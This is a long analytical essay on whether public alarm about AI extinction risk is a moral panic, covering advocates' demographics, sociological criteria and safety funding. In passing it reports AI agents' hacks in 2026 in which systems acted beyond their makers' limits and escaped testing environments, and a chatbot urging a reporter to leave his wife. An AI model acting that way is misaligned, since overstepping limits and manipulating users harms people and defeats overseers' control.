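Saeri and colleagues' 2025 Delphi panel is closer to AI safety, because its members had to have worked or published on AI risk. Women made up 26.4% of those who gave their gender, almost exactly the same share as among effective altruists. Of the 211 members who gave a region, 79% came from North America or Europe. If the other 61 all lived elsewhere, that share would fall to 61%. Two members gave their region as Africa and three as Latin America and the Caribbean, which is very few for a panel rating dangers to the whole world.

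The "technology" part of the claim fits the panel badly. About 69% of those who named a type of employer worked for universities or other research organisations, and only 4% worked for a frontier AI company. Some panel members also belong on the ethics side of the field, since 100 of the 272 claimed expertise in discrimination. The published breakdown doesn't cover ethnicity or age.

### The names at the top of one letter

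None of these studies counts people who publicly warn of extinction. The one-sentence statement of 2023 provides a small sample of them, though some signatories, like Schneier, didn't take "extinction" literally. The Center for AI Safety's online list of signatories begins with 50 names, each with a job title, and anyone can repeat the count that follows. The count is based on sex as inferred from names and public information, and on occupation and region as taken from the 2023 job titles.

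Of the 50 people on the list, 37 are men, 12 (24%) are women, and one, Taiwan's former digital minister Audrey Tang, is non-binary. Women are less common among the 29 people the centre labels AI scientists (five) than among the other 21 (seven).

Twenty-one of the 50 had a post at a technology company, and 22 had only an academic one. The remaining seven included a US congressman, Bill Gates and a former UN disarmament chief. Five of the 50 worked in mainland China, and Tang worked in Taiwan. Everyone else was in North America or Europe, if Russia counts as Europe. Nobody was based in Africa, Latin America or India. The centre doesn't give anyone's ethnicity, and names are an unreliable guide to it, but the list includes scientists from Tsinghua University and the Chinese Academy of Sciences, so it isn't all white.

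Job titles don't show people's ages either, but four of the 50 are emeritus professors, which suggests that the best-known people giving the warning are often much older than the members of the movement behind some of it. Hinton is 78. Coxon, at 27, is unusually young for a famous advocate but a fairly typical age for an effective altruist.

Few women appear near the top of the list. The first 20 names include two, the computer scientists Dawn Song and Anca Dragan, and the next 20 include nine. The order matters because few readers get to the thirtieth name. The Center for AI Safety's press release begins its account of the notable signatories with ten men. DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* names Hinton, Bengio, Hassabis and Altman first. The people the public heard about were therefore more uniformly male than the 50 the centre put forward. The centre chose those 50,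 so the count can't be extended to the hundreds who signed.

The 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence had a different mix of signatories. A critic could fairly call the 25 named in Hardin's press release mostly male, but not mostly from technology. Four are women (16%, lower than in 2023): Susan Rice, the former Irish president Mary Robinson, the Duchess of Sussex and the Nobel laureate Beatrice Fihn. Only Bengio, Hinton, Stuart Russell and Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak made their names in computing. The others include a retired admiral, two evangelical leaders, an adviser to the Pope and the musician will.i.am.

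Only staff of AI companies could sign Pacing the Frontier, the employees' letter of July 2026. The signatories' sex ratio is harder to establish because nearly a quarter of the signatures in akrolsmir's copy are anonymous. A letter from AI company staff would have mostly male signatories whatever it said. In November 2023, about 700 of OpenAI's roughly 750 employees signed a letter demanding Altman's return as chief executive, and AKAS found that more than 75% of those who signed were men.

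### How many women to expect

A list with hardly any women on it may reflect its compiler's prejudice, or it may only reflect a field with few women. Comparing the list with a random draw from the field helps to separate the two. Women are often said to make up 22% of AI professionals. A list of 20 names drawn at random from that population would include 4.4 women on average. The chance of drawing none is 0.78 to the power of 20, or 0.7%, and the chance of drawing exactly one is 20 × 0.22 × 0.78 to the power of 19, or 3.9%. So slightly less than 5% of such lists would include one woman or none.

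The 22% figure is several years old. The nearest recent equivalent is Euronews's "less than one in four", which is only an upper limit, so the true share may have hardly changed. The result depends much more on which population the names are supposed to come from than on the age of the figure.

| Assumed share of women | Where the share comes from | Average number in a list of 20 | Chance of one or none | Chance of two or fewer |
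|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | Upper limit for AI professionals, from Euronews | 5.0 | 2% | 9% |
| 22% | Older figure for AI professionals | 4.4 | 5% | 15% |
| 12% | AI researchers in 2019, as cited in The Sociable | 2.4 | 29% | 56% |
| 6% | Most-cited AI academics, from the Reuters Institute | 1.2 | 66% | 89% |

The first 20 names on the extinction statement include two women, which is not very surprising under any of these assumptions. The full 50 include 12 women, and a random draw of 50 AI professionals would include 11 or 12 on average. A list of 20 with only one woman would look suspicious if the compiler chose from the whole profession, but ordinary if the compiler wanted only the most-cited academics.

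Organisers and reporters want prominent people for such lists, so the lower base rates are more realistic. But a base rate of 6% already reflects whatever kept women out of the top 300. Comparing a list with that rate can therefore clear its compiler of bias against women, but not the profession.

Women are about a quarter of effective altruists, of the Delphi panel and of the lead signatories, and slightly less than a quarter of the AI workforce. Critics therefore cannot treat the advocates' sex ratio as a sign that a particular movement assembled them, since almost any group of people who know a lot about AI would have a similar ratio.

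### Women in the general public are more wary of AI

Among the public, women worry more about AI than men do. The most careful recent evidence is a study that Beatrice Magistro and four colleagues published in *PNAS Nexus* in January 2026. Magistro explains it in Northeastern Global News' *Faced with uncertainty, women are more skeptical of AI than men* (2026). The study asked about 3,000 Americans and Canadians to rate, from 0 to 10, whether the risks of generative AI outweigh its benefits. According to Caltech, where one of the co-authors works, the respondents were surveyed in November 2023 and came from a YouGov panel that people choose to join.

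NDTV reports averages of 4.87 for women and 4.38 for men, so the women's average was about 11% higher. Northeastern's article presents this as women being 11% more likely to think that the risks outweigh the benefits, which doesn't follow from the averages. Both averages are below the middle of the scale, so neither sex was especially pessimistic.

Magistro and her colleagues attribute the gap to women's greater aversion to risk in general and to their having more to lose from AI, through displaced jobs, bias or wider pay gaps. They measured risk aversion by offering a choice between a certain $1,000 and an even chance of $2,000 or nothing. The best support for their explanation is that the gap disappeared when respondents were told that AI was certain to create jobs, and women became markedly more sceptical only when the effect on employment was uncertain.

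All this concerns AI at work, and people can worry about their jobs without thinking about extinction. *The social anatomy of AI anxiety* is more relevant because one of its nine scales measures fear of a "cybernetic revolt". Women scored 3.10 and men 2.95. Answers varied so much within each sex that a randomly chosen woman would be more fearful than a randomly chosen man only about 53% of the time. The difference is barely statistically significant (p = 0.04), which is weak evidence when it is one of nine comparisons. In the same study, men were slightly more anxious than women about being replaced at work, which seems to conflict with Magistro's account, although the two studies asked different questions.

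Other studies have found results similar to Magistro's. In *Gender differences in artificial intelligence*, women reported more anxiety about AI than men did and a less positive attitude towards it. They also rated their own knowledge of it lower and used it less. Policy polls have found that women support regulating AI and pausing its development more than men do, and are more likely to expect harm from it.

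This counts against Book's psychological explanation. He suggests that men dread being replaced or dominated by their own creations, and calls these "very masculine instincts". If he were right, we would expect men in general to be more afraid of AI than women, but the surveys mostly find the reverse. If he meant only the rich men who run technology companies, surveys of the public can't test his claim. He would then be guessing at the motives of a few individuals, and the fact that they are men would explain very little.

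### The women who warned about other harms

Book's stronger argument is that women had been warning about AI for years and hardly anyone listened "until the White Guys were worried". He lists ten women, including Gebru, Buolamwini and O'Neil, who had documented how AI systems discriminate by race, sex or class. He says these women received a little attention at the time, and that the press later gave far more to men with a different fear.

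Coverage in 2023 was certainly unequal. According to the AKAS article hosted by Simon Fraser University, Altman alone received twice as many mentions as all 42 women on *Time*'s list. It is much less clear that this was because they were women. Most of the people on Book's list warned about discrimination, which makes a less dramatic headline than the end of humanity, and few of them ran companies. The Reuters Institute's figures suggest that working in industry increases a person's coverage more than being a man does. Gebru and Altman differ in sex, subject and job, so comparing their coverage can't show which of these mattered.

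A better test would compare people who differ in only one of these respects. Mira Murati and Daniela Amodei signed the extinction statement while holding senior posts at OpenAI and Anthropic, yet neither became as publicly associated with the warning as Altman and Dario Amodei. That fits Book's suspicion, but the men were chief executives, and reporters usually prefer to quote the person in charge.

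The AKAS article also discusses Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, who lost their seats on OpenAI's board after voting to remove Altman in November 2023. The company's first new board was entirely male, and the article warns that concerns like theirs will now go unheard. But two men, Ilya Sutskever and Adam D'Angelo, had also voted to remove Altman, and only D'Angelo kept his seat. Toner and McCauley may have been easier to push out because they were women, but being on the losing side was probably enough.

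Book also has to explain why the attention came when it did. He writes that AI was no more dangerous than it had been five years earlier, so only the people speaking had changed. This was doubtful even then, when ChatGPT had just shown millions of people what the new systems could do, and it is very hard to defend after the hacks of summer 2026. Some of the sudden interest surely came from changes in the technology. That doesn't excuse editors who overlooked the earlier warnings, many of which were about harms that had already happened to identifiable people.

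### Whether the messenger changes minds

Some people within AI safety have worried that their own spokesmen put the public off. They reason that if everyone who warns of extinction is a nerdy white man, other people may conclude that it isn't a worry for people like them. Women are more concerned than men, so at least the simplest version of this theory, under which they would be less concerned, looks wrong.

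A subtler version of the claim could still be true. Women may be more wary of AI for reasons of their own, such as those Magistro gives, and might be even more worried if they heard the warnings from other women. Comparing men's and women's views can't settle this, because nobody knows what women would think if different people gave the warnings.

An experiment could come much closer to showing whether a speaker's identity changes how readers respond, and it wouldn't be hard to run. Researchers would give everyone the same warning, attribute it at random to speakers of different sexes, ethnic groups and occupations, and compare how worried the readers were. Field's experiment with short readings can't show this. Its three warnings were all by men, and each had a different text, so any difference in their effects could have been due to the argument.

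Attracting attention is also different from persuading people. Leike, Sharma and Coxon were all men who gave warnings as they left leading laboratories, yet Coxon's post drew far more views than the other two. Their sex and occupation can't explain that difference, but their occupation may well have been what got all three a hearing, since a schoolteacher who resigned over the same fear would probably not have been covered even by a local newspaper.

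## Does the alarm meet the sociological test of a moral panic?

People who call the alarm about AI a moral panic often mean only that it is exaggerated. Sociologists use the term more strictly, with criteria for recognising a moral panic and competing explanations of how one starts. Critics who use the term should be willing to apply them.

### Cohen's account and the five criteria

In the early 1960s two British youth subcultures, the Mods and the Rockers, had some skirmishes at seaside resorts. Newspapers, courts and politicians reacted as though the country were in danger. The sociologist Stanley Cohen became more interested in this reaction than in the fights, and described it in his 1972 book *Folk Devils and Moral Panics*. Critcher (2008), in *Moral Panic Analysis*, divides Cohen's account into six steps:

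1. People come to see a condition, an episode or a group as a threat to society's values and interests.
2. The mass media present the threat in a stereotyped way.
3. Editors, bishops, politicians and other respectable people take a stand against it.
4. Accredited experts announce their diagnoses and solutions.
5. The authorities develop new ways of coping or, more often, fall back on old ones.
6. The problem disappears, sinks from view or gets worse.

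Folk devils are the people who get the blame. The press exaggerated what the Mods and Rockers had done, predicted worse, and repeated the names until the names themselves sounded threatening. Cohen thought journalists were following their normal habits, which favour news of anything that disrupts the social order, rather than conspiring.

In 1994 Goode and Ben-Yehuda, two sociologists who knew Cohen's work well, published five criteria that researchers still use:

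- **Concern.** People worry more than before about the behaviour of some group and its consequences.
- **Hostility.** They treat the group as an enemy of respectable society.
- **Consensus.** Society as a whole, or a sizeable part of it, agrees that the threat is real and that the group is causing it.
- **Disproportion.** The concern is greater than the actual harm warrants.
- **Volatility.** The panic erupts suddenly and may fade just as fast.

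They consider disproportion fundamental. An episode could have the other four features and still be a sensible response to a real danger.

In *On the concept of moral panic*, Garland (2008) argues that this list omits two parts of Cohen's idea. A moral panic involves moral soul-searching, and its participants treat the problem as a symptom of a deeper malaise. For example, after a series of fatal shootings in London in 2007, an opposition spokesman declared that Britain needed to be "recivilized" and mentioned its obesity, burglary rate and children's allergies.

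### What "manufactured" asserts

Goode and Ben-Yehuda compare three explanations of where panics come from. In the grassroots explanation, widespread anxiety comes first, and campaigners and the media respond to it. In the elite-engineered explanation, powerful people promote alarm that they know is exaggerated, to divert attention from problems they can't or won't solve. In the interest-group explanation, the pressure comes from the middle ranks of society, such as professional bodies, religious groups and the police.

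Anyone who calls the alarm about AI manufactured asserts one of the last two explanations. Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, argues that elites engineered it. He compares the AI companies with the cigarette executives who met at the Plaza Hotel in New York in December 1953 and decided to answer the evidence against smoking by asking for more research. In his view, the AI companies protect themselves from regulation by flooding public debate with potential future risks. Wojick's charge that altruists' money pays for action groups is closer to the interest-group explanation, although that explanation concerns middle-ranking groups and some of the donors are billionaires.

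The elite version is harder to prove, because it requires the people responsible to know that they are exaggerating. Altman's 2015 warning is some evidence against it, because he wrote it before OpenAI existed. An executive who sincerely fears the technology may still benefit from the alarm, but he isn't engineering a panic in Goode and Ben-Yehuda's sense. The interest-group version doesn't require anyone to be lying, but it does require the alarm to be excessive, since people also organise and fund campaigns against real dangers such as smoking.

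Goode and Ben-Yehuda think elites are marginal and the most effective panics combine grassroots feeling with middle-class agitation. The reaction to Coxon's resignation arguably fits this better than either version of "manufactured". If Lichtenberg is right that the public was already angry about data centres, a campaign could have used that anger without having to create it.

An industry can, however, provoke a panic about its own product. Garland cites research on Acid House, whose record producers wanted publicity and tried to start a moral panic about Ecstasy at raves. Rock musicians had been shocking parents for the same reason since Elvis. These examples make it less far-fetched that AI companies' warnings are marketing, though record producers, unlike some AI companies, didn't usually ask the government to slow their industry down.

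### The technopanic argument

Adam Thierer, the policy analyst who supplied Weiss-Blatt's seventh criterion for a doomer, has applied the idea of moral panic to technology since at least 2013. He defines technopanics as "intense public, political, and academic responses" to new media or technologies. *The AI Technopanic and Its Effects* (Weiss-Blatt, Thierer and Barkley, 2024) extends the argument to AI. It argues that campaigners appeal to fear and inflate the threat, that the media compete to publish the most outlandish version, and that frightened politicians then pass stringent rules, so the public loses any benefits those rules prevent.

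They list four signs that a piece of writing belongs to the technopanic. It uses quasi-religious language about godlike machines or the end times. It repeatedly refers to films such as *The Terminator*, then expresses sympathy for violence or uprisings against the technology. It calls for sweeping, perhaps global, controls, and it ignores the costs of its own proposals.

These signs are fairly easy to check, and some of the examples fit them well. Michael Cuenco, an editor at *American Affairs*, called for a "Butlerian Jihad", named after the war in the *Dune* novels in which people destroy nearly all computers. Yudkowsky wrote in *Time* that countries should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike. But Weiss-Blatt and colleagues chose their examples because they were extreme, so the examples can't show how common such writing was.

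A larger problem is that neither the definition nor the signs refer to the size of the danger. An intense response to a real danger would count as a technopanic under Thierer's definition, and a writer could show all four signs and still be right about the danger. Some proposals deserve criticism for ignoring their downsides, but that isn't evidence that AI is safe. Weiss-Blatt and colleagues concede that their label doesn't mean the technology is harmless.

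The psychologist Amy Orben offers a more careful theory of why such alarms recur, which she calls the "Sisyphean cycle of technology panics". The public becomes worried about a new technology, and politicians take up the worry and leave scientists to find answers. The scientists start almost from scratch because they treat each technology as unprecedented, and before they have learned much, worry shifts to a newer one. *Psychology needs to get tired of winning* quotes her warning that psychologists could become accomplices in this cycle.

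Orben's theory is about research on technologies such as radio, television and social media, where scientists mostly responded to worries that others already had. But with AI, researchers and philosophers were discussing extinction for years before most of the public had heard of the idea. Her first step, public worry about a technology already in people's homes, therefore can't explain where the warnings came from, though that doesn't make them correct.

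### Academic studies of AI as a moral panic

*From moral panic to pragmatic governance* (2026), an academic article on AI in employment, education and ethics, defines a moral panic by "disproportionate threat construction and volatile amplification". This definition keeps two of the five criteria but drops hostility and consensus, the two that the alarm about extinction fits worst. The article calls fears of human extinction "clearly exaggerated", but it focuses on jobs, schools and discrimination and says little about why. To show media alarm, it cites three headlines, from *The Guardian* in 2020, *The Times* in 2021 and CNN in 2024. Only the CNN headline mentions extinction, and three examples are too few to show how common alarmed coverage was.

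Other scholars study how the idea of extinction by AI took shape. *Sci-Fi-Pilled Male Myth-Making* (Horváthová, 2025), a master's dissertation at the London School of Economics, uses critical discourse analysis, which reads texts closely for what they reveal about power. In a university talk, *The Social Construction of AI as Existential Risk*, Galanos examines how different social groups have shaped the meanings of "artificial intelligence" and "existential risk". Such work may explain why the framing appealed to certain people, but it doesn't establish whether they were exaggerating.

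To measure a panic in the press, researchers would need a large random sample of articles from several years, with coders recording how alarming each one was and whether it mentioned extinction. AKAS and the Reuters Institute counted whom reporters quoted or named, and those counts don't measure how alarming the coverage was.

### Concern

Opinion polls, media coverage and lobbying, the usual measures of concern, all suggest that people are concerned about AI. In a May 2023 Reuters/Ipsos poll, 61% of Americans agreed that AI posed a risk to humanity. Members of Congress have since introduced the AI Kill Switch Act.

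The concern is shallower than the 61% suggests. When the research group Rethink Priorities asked Americans in the same year what was most likely to cause human extinction, only about 4% chose AI, while about ten times as many chose nuclear war. Among the public, as among AI researchers, many people accept when asked that AI could be disastrous, but few name it first.

Both polls are three years old, and people may well be more worried now. The public's dislike of data centres in September 2026 doesn't prove that they are, because people can oppose a data centre over its noise or their electricity bills without thinking about extinction.

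### Hostility

Coxon and Senator Murphy both accused the AI companies of recklessness, so the alarm does blame somebody. But the companies are unusual folk devils. In the classic cases, the folk devils were teenagers, drug users or young black men, who had little means of answering back. AI companies are extremely rich and can hire many lobbyists, and some of their executives also endorse the warnings.

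The machines themselves fit the role of folk devils only partly. Cohen's definition allows the threat to be a "condition" rather than a group. But a machine that doesn't yet exist can't feel stigma or react to it by behaving worse, as Cohen thought a stigmatised group might.

The moral element that Garland emphasises is also stronger in some warnings than in others. It is strong in a column by Peggy Noonan of *The Wall Street Journal*, which Weiss-Blatt and colleagues quote. She compared developing AI to biting the apple in Eden, and suspected that the people behind it want to be God. Others, like Hubinger, mostly argue that nobody knows how to control a superintelligence, a technical claim that would be just as worrying if everyone at the AI companies had good motives.

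### Consensus

The agreement among politicians is unusual. Sanders and Cruz both expressed alarm in September 2026, and Susan Rice and Steve Bannon signed the same statement a year earlier. In May 2023 Robert Wiblin, formerly head of the Centre for Effective Altruism, said that fears of extinction by AI had "largely won the public debate".

The alarm about AI meets the criterion of agreement among a "sizeable part" of society only if a fairly small part counts as sizeable. In Stuart Hall and colleagues' account of the 1970s mugging panic, police chiefs, judges, politicians and editors appeared to speak "with one voice". Opinion on AI is more divided. In Field's survey of experts, 43% thought that catastrophic risks were overstated. LeCun has dismissed these risks for years, and several newspaper columnists have accused people who raise the alarm of selling a product.

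The alarm's failure to meet the test of consensus may be only weak evidence against calling it a moral panic today. Garland, following other sociologists, argues that consensual panics have become rare because there are more media outlets, and more experts and activists willing to contradict an official story. He thinks many disputes now look more like culture wars, in which groups of comparable strength fight over whose values should prevail. The dispute about AI resembles a culture war in its personal abuse, but its sides don't match the usual political parties.

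### Volatility

Attention to extinction has risen and fallen. Weiss-Blatt and colleagues trace the first rise to June 2022, when the Google engineer Blake Lemoine said that one of the company's chatbots was sentient. Most early coverage of ChatGPT was about copyright and cheating. In February 2023 the *New York Times* reporter Kevin Roose published a disturbing conversation with Microsoft's Bing chatbot, in which the chatbot urged him to leave his wife. The two open letters came next, and by June *Time* had "THE END OF HUMANITY" on its cover.

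In May 2024, Weiss-Blatt and colleagues were still describing that year as a banner year for AI technopanics. The subject receded later that year and returned with the hacks and resignations of 2026. Coxon's post drew more than a hundred times as many views as Sharma's had seven months earlier, though the danger can't have grown that much in between.

This fits the criterion of volatility, but so does most news. Interest in earthquakes is just as volatile, even though earthquakes are a real danger. The advocates' beliefs have been far steadier than the coverage. Yudkowsky has been giving much the same warning for well over a decade, including in years when almost no newspaper reported it.

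Panics also tend to leave behind laws or official bodies. Britain set up what is now its AI Security Institute in November 2023, and the institute outlasted that year's news coverage. Garland warns against attributing such legacies to panic alone. For example, countries built large systems to protect children from abuse after periods of lurid coverage, but much of the abuse was real and would have required a response anyway.

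### Whether the advocates have become folk devils

Some critics treat the advocates much as the newspapers in Cohen's study treated the Mods and Rockers. Weiss-Blatt's seven-part definition of a doomer is a stereotype, and Andreessen in effect accuses people who delay AI of causing deaths.

The attack on Sam Altman's home in 2026 makes the charge of violence more serious. Weiss-Blatt and colleagues had already listed sympathy for violent action as a sign of technopanic. One good example is the neuroscientist Erik Hoel, who suggested in February 2023 that activists vandalise the offices of Microsoft and OpenAI. He also wrote that "panic is necessary", so he is a rare exception to Garland's rule that people never describe their own reaction as a panic.

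One attack can't show what tens of thousands of signatories think. A writer who presents it as representative of the movement is treating an incident as a symptom, as editors did with the seaside fights. But advocates can't simply dismiss any link between their words and violence. Someone who believes a company is about to kill everyone could conclude that almost anything is justified to stop it, so advocates have good reason to argue against that conclusion in public. Investigators would need to know what the attacker had read and believed to establish a connection in this case.

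The advocates are also too influential to be typical folk devils. They include the Nobel prizewinner Geoffrey Hinton and the heads of the largest AI companies, and senators ask them for briefings. An unknown protester outside Anthropic's offices fits the description better.

### Disproportion when nobody agrees on the danger

Goode and Ben-Yehuda call a reaction disproportionate if it exceeds what people would feel "if concern were directly proportional to objective harm". This test works fairly well for harm that has already happened. In the 1980s, for example, American campaigners claimed that 1.5 million children went missing every year, a figure that journalists were able to check and eventually discredited.

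Extinction can't be counted in this way. The nearest equivalent to objective harm is probably the chance of the disaster multiplied by the number of people it would kill. If AI has a 10% chance of killing all 8 billion people, the expected number of deaths is 800 million. If the chance is 0.01%, it is 800,000. The 10% is roughly the median estimate among AI researchers and the 0.01% is roughly the lowest figure from forecasting tournaments, although the two concern different outcomes and periods. Even the lower chance would justify some concern. A sceptic who puts the chance at one in a billion gets eight expected deaths, and can reasonably call the alarm absurd.

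Many sceptics reject the multiplication because anyone could use it to demand enormous sacrifices by imagining a large enough catastrophe and attaching a small, invented probability to it. That worry is reasonable when the chance is one in a billion, but it is much weaker at 10%, where most people would take precautions without doing any arithmetic. Whether the alarm is proportionate depends almost entirely on how likely the disaster is, with or without the multiplication. Someone who calls the alarm a panic has already assumed the disaster is unlikely, so the label can't be evidence that it is.

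### Waddington, Ungar and a partial reply

Hall and colleagues argued in 1978 that Britain's fear of mugging was a moral panic. In 1986 the criminologist P. J. Waddington disputed their reading of the robbery statistics and objected that they had no standard for how much alarm a given amount of robbery justifies. Agreeing on the right level of alarm is much harder for an AI catastrophe, which has never occurred, than for crimes that the police had recorded.

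Sheldon Ungar objected in 2001 that moral panic theory was designed for a different sort of fear. Moral panics are typically local and steered from above, and some remedy is available. The newer fears of what sociologists call the risk society, such as nuclear accidents and climate change, are global, often come from below, and involve scientific disputes that are very hard to resolve. Fear of AI belongs with the second group in most respects, although much of the alarm came from experts and executives rather than from below.

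Hier doubts that the two kinds of fear are so different, and expects a risk society to produce more moral panics. Garland also thinks the distinction can be exaggerated, because people who start by worrying about their health often end up condemning somebody's way of life. Noonan's column is an example. But neither Hier nor Garland provides the missing measure of the threat.

Cohen's defence of the concept is more useful here. He says the point of the analysis is to find out whether people are distorting and exaggerating a problem, which may still be real. Goode defends it similarly, using the LSD scare, in which campaigners relied on sensational anecdotes and bogus claims. On this view, researchers can check whether particular statements go beyond the evidence the speaker had, without knowing the true probability of extinction.

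Some statements about AI do meet the sociological test of a moral panic, including the newspaper reports that overstated AI Impacts' result. Jaan Tallinn said in 2023 that he had never met anyone in an AI laboratory who put the risk of "blowing up the planet" below 1%. This may have been true of the people he had met, but LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, thought the danger negligible.

Critics exaggerate too. El Louadi (2025), in *Humanity in the Age of AI*, says that two 2025 publications, Yudkowsky and Soares's book and the scenario *AI 2027*, both predict that humanity will almost certainly be destroyed or made obsolete within a decade. But people survive in one of the two endings of *AI 2027*. El Louadi's approach is still the right way to judge whether the alarm is proportionate. He breaks the case for extinction into an intelligence explosion, a superintelligence and a lethal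 misalignment of its goals, and examines each link. If he can show that one link is very weak, he will have shown that much of the alarm is excessive without needing a theory of moral panics.

Checking a movement's statements one at a time may not show whether the danger is real, because a movement can make many exaggerated claims about a real danger. The criminologist Philip Jenkins learned this when he set out to debunk the fear of child pornography on the internet. He had spent a decade arguing that the public overestimated various threats, but he found that this one was neglected and worse than he had imagined. His case also shows that a scholar of moral panics can change his mind in response to evidence.

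### The record of earlier scares

Another way to estimate the danger is to look at how earlier alarms turned out. Socrates feared that writing would ruin people's memories, and Conrad Gessner complained in the sixteenth century that printing would overwhelm people with information. According to *When AI ethicists shoot from the hip*, technologies from portable cameras to drones have set off "privacy panic cycles" that faded as people got used to them. *How Humanity Has Always Feared Change*, a 2025 editorial, places fears about AI in the same tradition.

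Most of these alarms were about morals, memory or privacy. Fear that a technology will end the world seems to be much more recent. Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (2026) looks for it at the start of the Industrial Revolution and finds none. The closest match before modern times is the Christian movements that expected the Last Judgment, but their members looked forward to a permanent utopia brought about by Christ. Palladium does find that belief in a technological apocalypse has very similar psychological effects on modern believers, which may be a reason to examine one's own certainty but isn't a reason to think the technology is harmless.

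*What I didn't grow up with is dangerous* finds that people with personal experience of a new technology are less likely to believe that it corrupts the young. If people feared AI mainly because it is unfamiliar, we would expect those who build it to worry least. Yet over a thousand employees of AI companies asked for help in pacing its development, and Hubinger works on these systems every day. This is only moderate evidence against the theory, because people who were already worried may have chosen such jobs.

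*AI and Rumors of Impending Doom*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, lists failed forecasts of catastrophe, including the population bomb and peak oil. One of its examples is badly chosen. A pundit warned in 2019 that the next pandemic could kill tens of millions of people, and CSIS replies that Covid-19 killed 7 million, but that figure counts only confirmed deaths. The World Health Organization estimated that the pandemic caused nearly 15 million deaths in 2020 and 2021 alone, so the pundit was not far wrong, and the warning came only months before the pandemic.

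The list has a more basic flaw. Nobody would be left to record a correct prediction of human extinction, so every such forecast on record must be either wrong or still open, however dangerous the world is. Failed predictions of smaller disasters are better evidence, provided the list also includes warnings that came true, such as those about asbestos and leaded petrol. CSIS also assumes what the list was supposed to establish when it says of the people who warn about AI that "the question is not whether they are right, since they are not", and moves on to their motives.

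Hindsight might not settle the matter either. Garland notes that sociologists at first declined to call the reaction to the attacks of 11 September 2001 a moral panic, partly because nobody knew how large the threat was, but that some began to do so about six years later. If AI causes no catastrophe by 2040, critics will say the alarm was baseless, and advocates will say the precautions worked. People still argue this way about the computer failures that didn't happen on 1 January 2000.

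### What the hacks of 2026 add

The hacks by AI agents that came to light in the summer of 2026 weaken one form of the charge of panic. Critics can no longer say, as Weiss-Blatt does in defining a doomer, that people who fear losing control of AI have no evidence at all. Well before any system acted outside its makers' limits on this scale, these people had predicted that capable systems might do so.

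They had also predicted extinction, and the hacks are much weaker evidence for that. Human criminals break into companies all the time. A sceptic can treat the incidents as failures of computer security that better isolation and monitoring would prevent, and can point out that none of them came close to a catastrophe. To cause extinction, an AI would have to be far more capable, pursue something incompatible with human survival, and overcome everyone who tried to stop it. The incidents are mainly evidence about whether developers can keep AI systems within bounds, and provide little evidence about whether those other conditions will be met.

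Advocates who present the hacks as a warning of extinction are treating an incident as a symptom of something larger, which is one of Garland's marks of a moral panic. Aviation investigators treat near misses the same way, and flying is safer because of it, but they can usually trace how a small fault would have led to a crash. Advocates can trace part of the path to extinction, since a system that escapes its testing environment is harder to switch off, but the later steps still rest mostly on argument. It therefore seems reasonable to be more worried about AI than before July 2026, and to want much stricter controls on testing, while being far less certain of doom than Yudkowsky.

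## Funding records and paid content

A campaign to frighten the public about AI would cost money, and charities publish a lot about their spending. In November 2025 David Sacks, then President Trump's AI adviser, blamed Americans' distrust of AI on a "Doomer Industrial Complex" financed by billionaires. Roytburg (2025) reports in *You don’t hate AI because of genuine dislike* that Sacks relied on research by Weiss-Blatt, who has published several totals for effective altruist donors' spending on existential risk from AI.

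### What the half-billion total counts

Weiss-Blatt's first total, from December 2023, was about $500 million, and another was $883 million. In a post saved to *Test Information Space*, an online bookmark collection, she wrote that both totals left out $665 million belonging to the Future of Life Institute. With that money included, she put them at about $1.1 billion and $1.5 billion.

The $500 million is a total of grants, whereas the $665 million is roughly what the institute received in 2021, when Vitalik Buterin, a founder of Ethereum, gave it a large amount of cryptocurrency. The two figures don't belong in the same sum, because money the institute still holds can't yet have contributed to public fear of AI, though the institute may one day spend it on a campaign.

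The $500 million figure is plausible. By far the largest donor was Open Philanthropy, which manages the giving of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, and renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025. Longterm Wiki's *Coefficient Giving* cites an outside count of $336 million in AI safety grants from the organization between 2017 and 2024, about 12% of its total giving. Jaan Tallinn and others could have supplied much of the rest. *How FTX's Collapse Impacts AI* reports that the charitable fund run by Sam Bankman-Fried's company had earmarked another $30 million.

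The outside count is probably too low. Coefficient's own figure for 2024 alone is $168 million, half of that eight-year total, so the count must omit some grants or use a narrower definition. The totals depend heavily on what counts as spending on existential risk. Bankman-Fried's company also invested $500 million in Anthropic, and including that would double Weiss-Blatt's first figure.

What the grants paid for matters more. Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) describes grants for tests of whether AI models can help with hacking or biological weapons, for software that checks AI-written code, and for scholarships. *Potential Risks from Advanced AI*, an older grant list from when the funder was called Open Philanthropy, puts $3.6 million for research on AI trends at MIT under the same heading as training camps and a policy group's advocacy. Open Philanthropy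 also gave OpenAI itself $30 million in 2017 for work on AI safety, which is hard to describe as funding a panic about OpenAI's products.

Critics' one good argument for including research is that it supplies the material for warnings. Jeffrey Ladish left Anthropic in 2022 and founded the nonprofit Palisade Research to study how AI can evade human control. He later decided that there was plenty of such research and that the field now needed people to explain it to the public. But most technical work is meant to solve the problem, and someone who only wanted to scare people would have little reason to fund it. Spending on technical work therefore belongs in a total for AI safety rather than one for "panic".

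Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) puts the organization's spending on technical AI safety at $46 million in 2024 and $157 million in 2025, or 27% and 45% of its AI safety total. The remainder includes security work and training, so it wasn't all spent on raising alarm, and the published totals don't show how much went to persuasion.

### The latest totals

Weiss-Blatt's totals are now badly out of date and too low. Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* reports that the organization committed $351 million to AI safety in 2025 and expects to commit over $1 billion in 2026. It committed $352 million in August 2026 alone, slightly more than in all of 2025. As recently as March, its chief executive warned that its AI giving might not increase dramatically in 2026.

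Coefficient's largest AI safety grant, $160 million, went to Resolution, a new alignment research organisation. Redwood Research, which helped investigate the attack on Hugging Face, will receive more than $70 million over two years. Coefficient attributes the increase in funding to rapid progress in AI, AI companies' growing revenue, and the expectation that new donors will soon arrive.

The *AI safety funder bulletin*, a digest posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, estimates that among the other donors, Longview Philanthropy directed $60 million in 2025, Tallinn's Survival and Flourishing Fund $35 million, and Macroscopic, a Swiss nonprofit, $30 million. Two smaller funders gave about $16 million between them. Adding Coefficient's own figure brings the total to roughly $490 million, though some money may be counted twice because funders also give to one another. The 2025 total is about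 as much as Weiss-Blatt counted for all the years up to December 2023.

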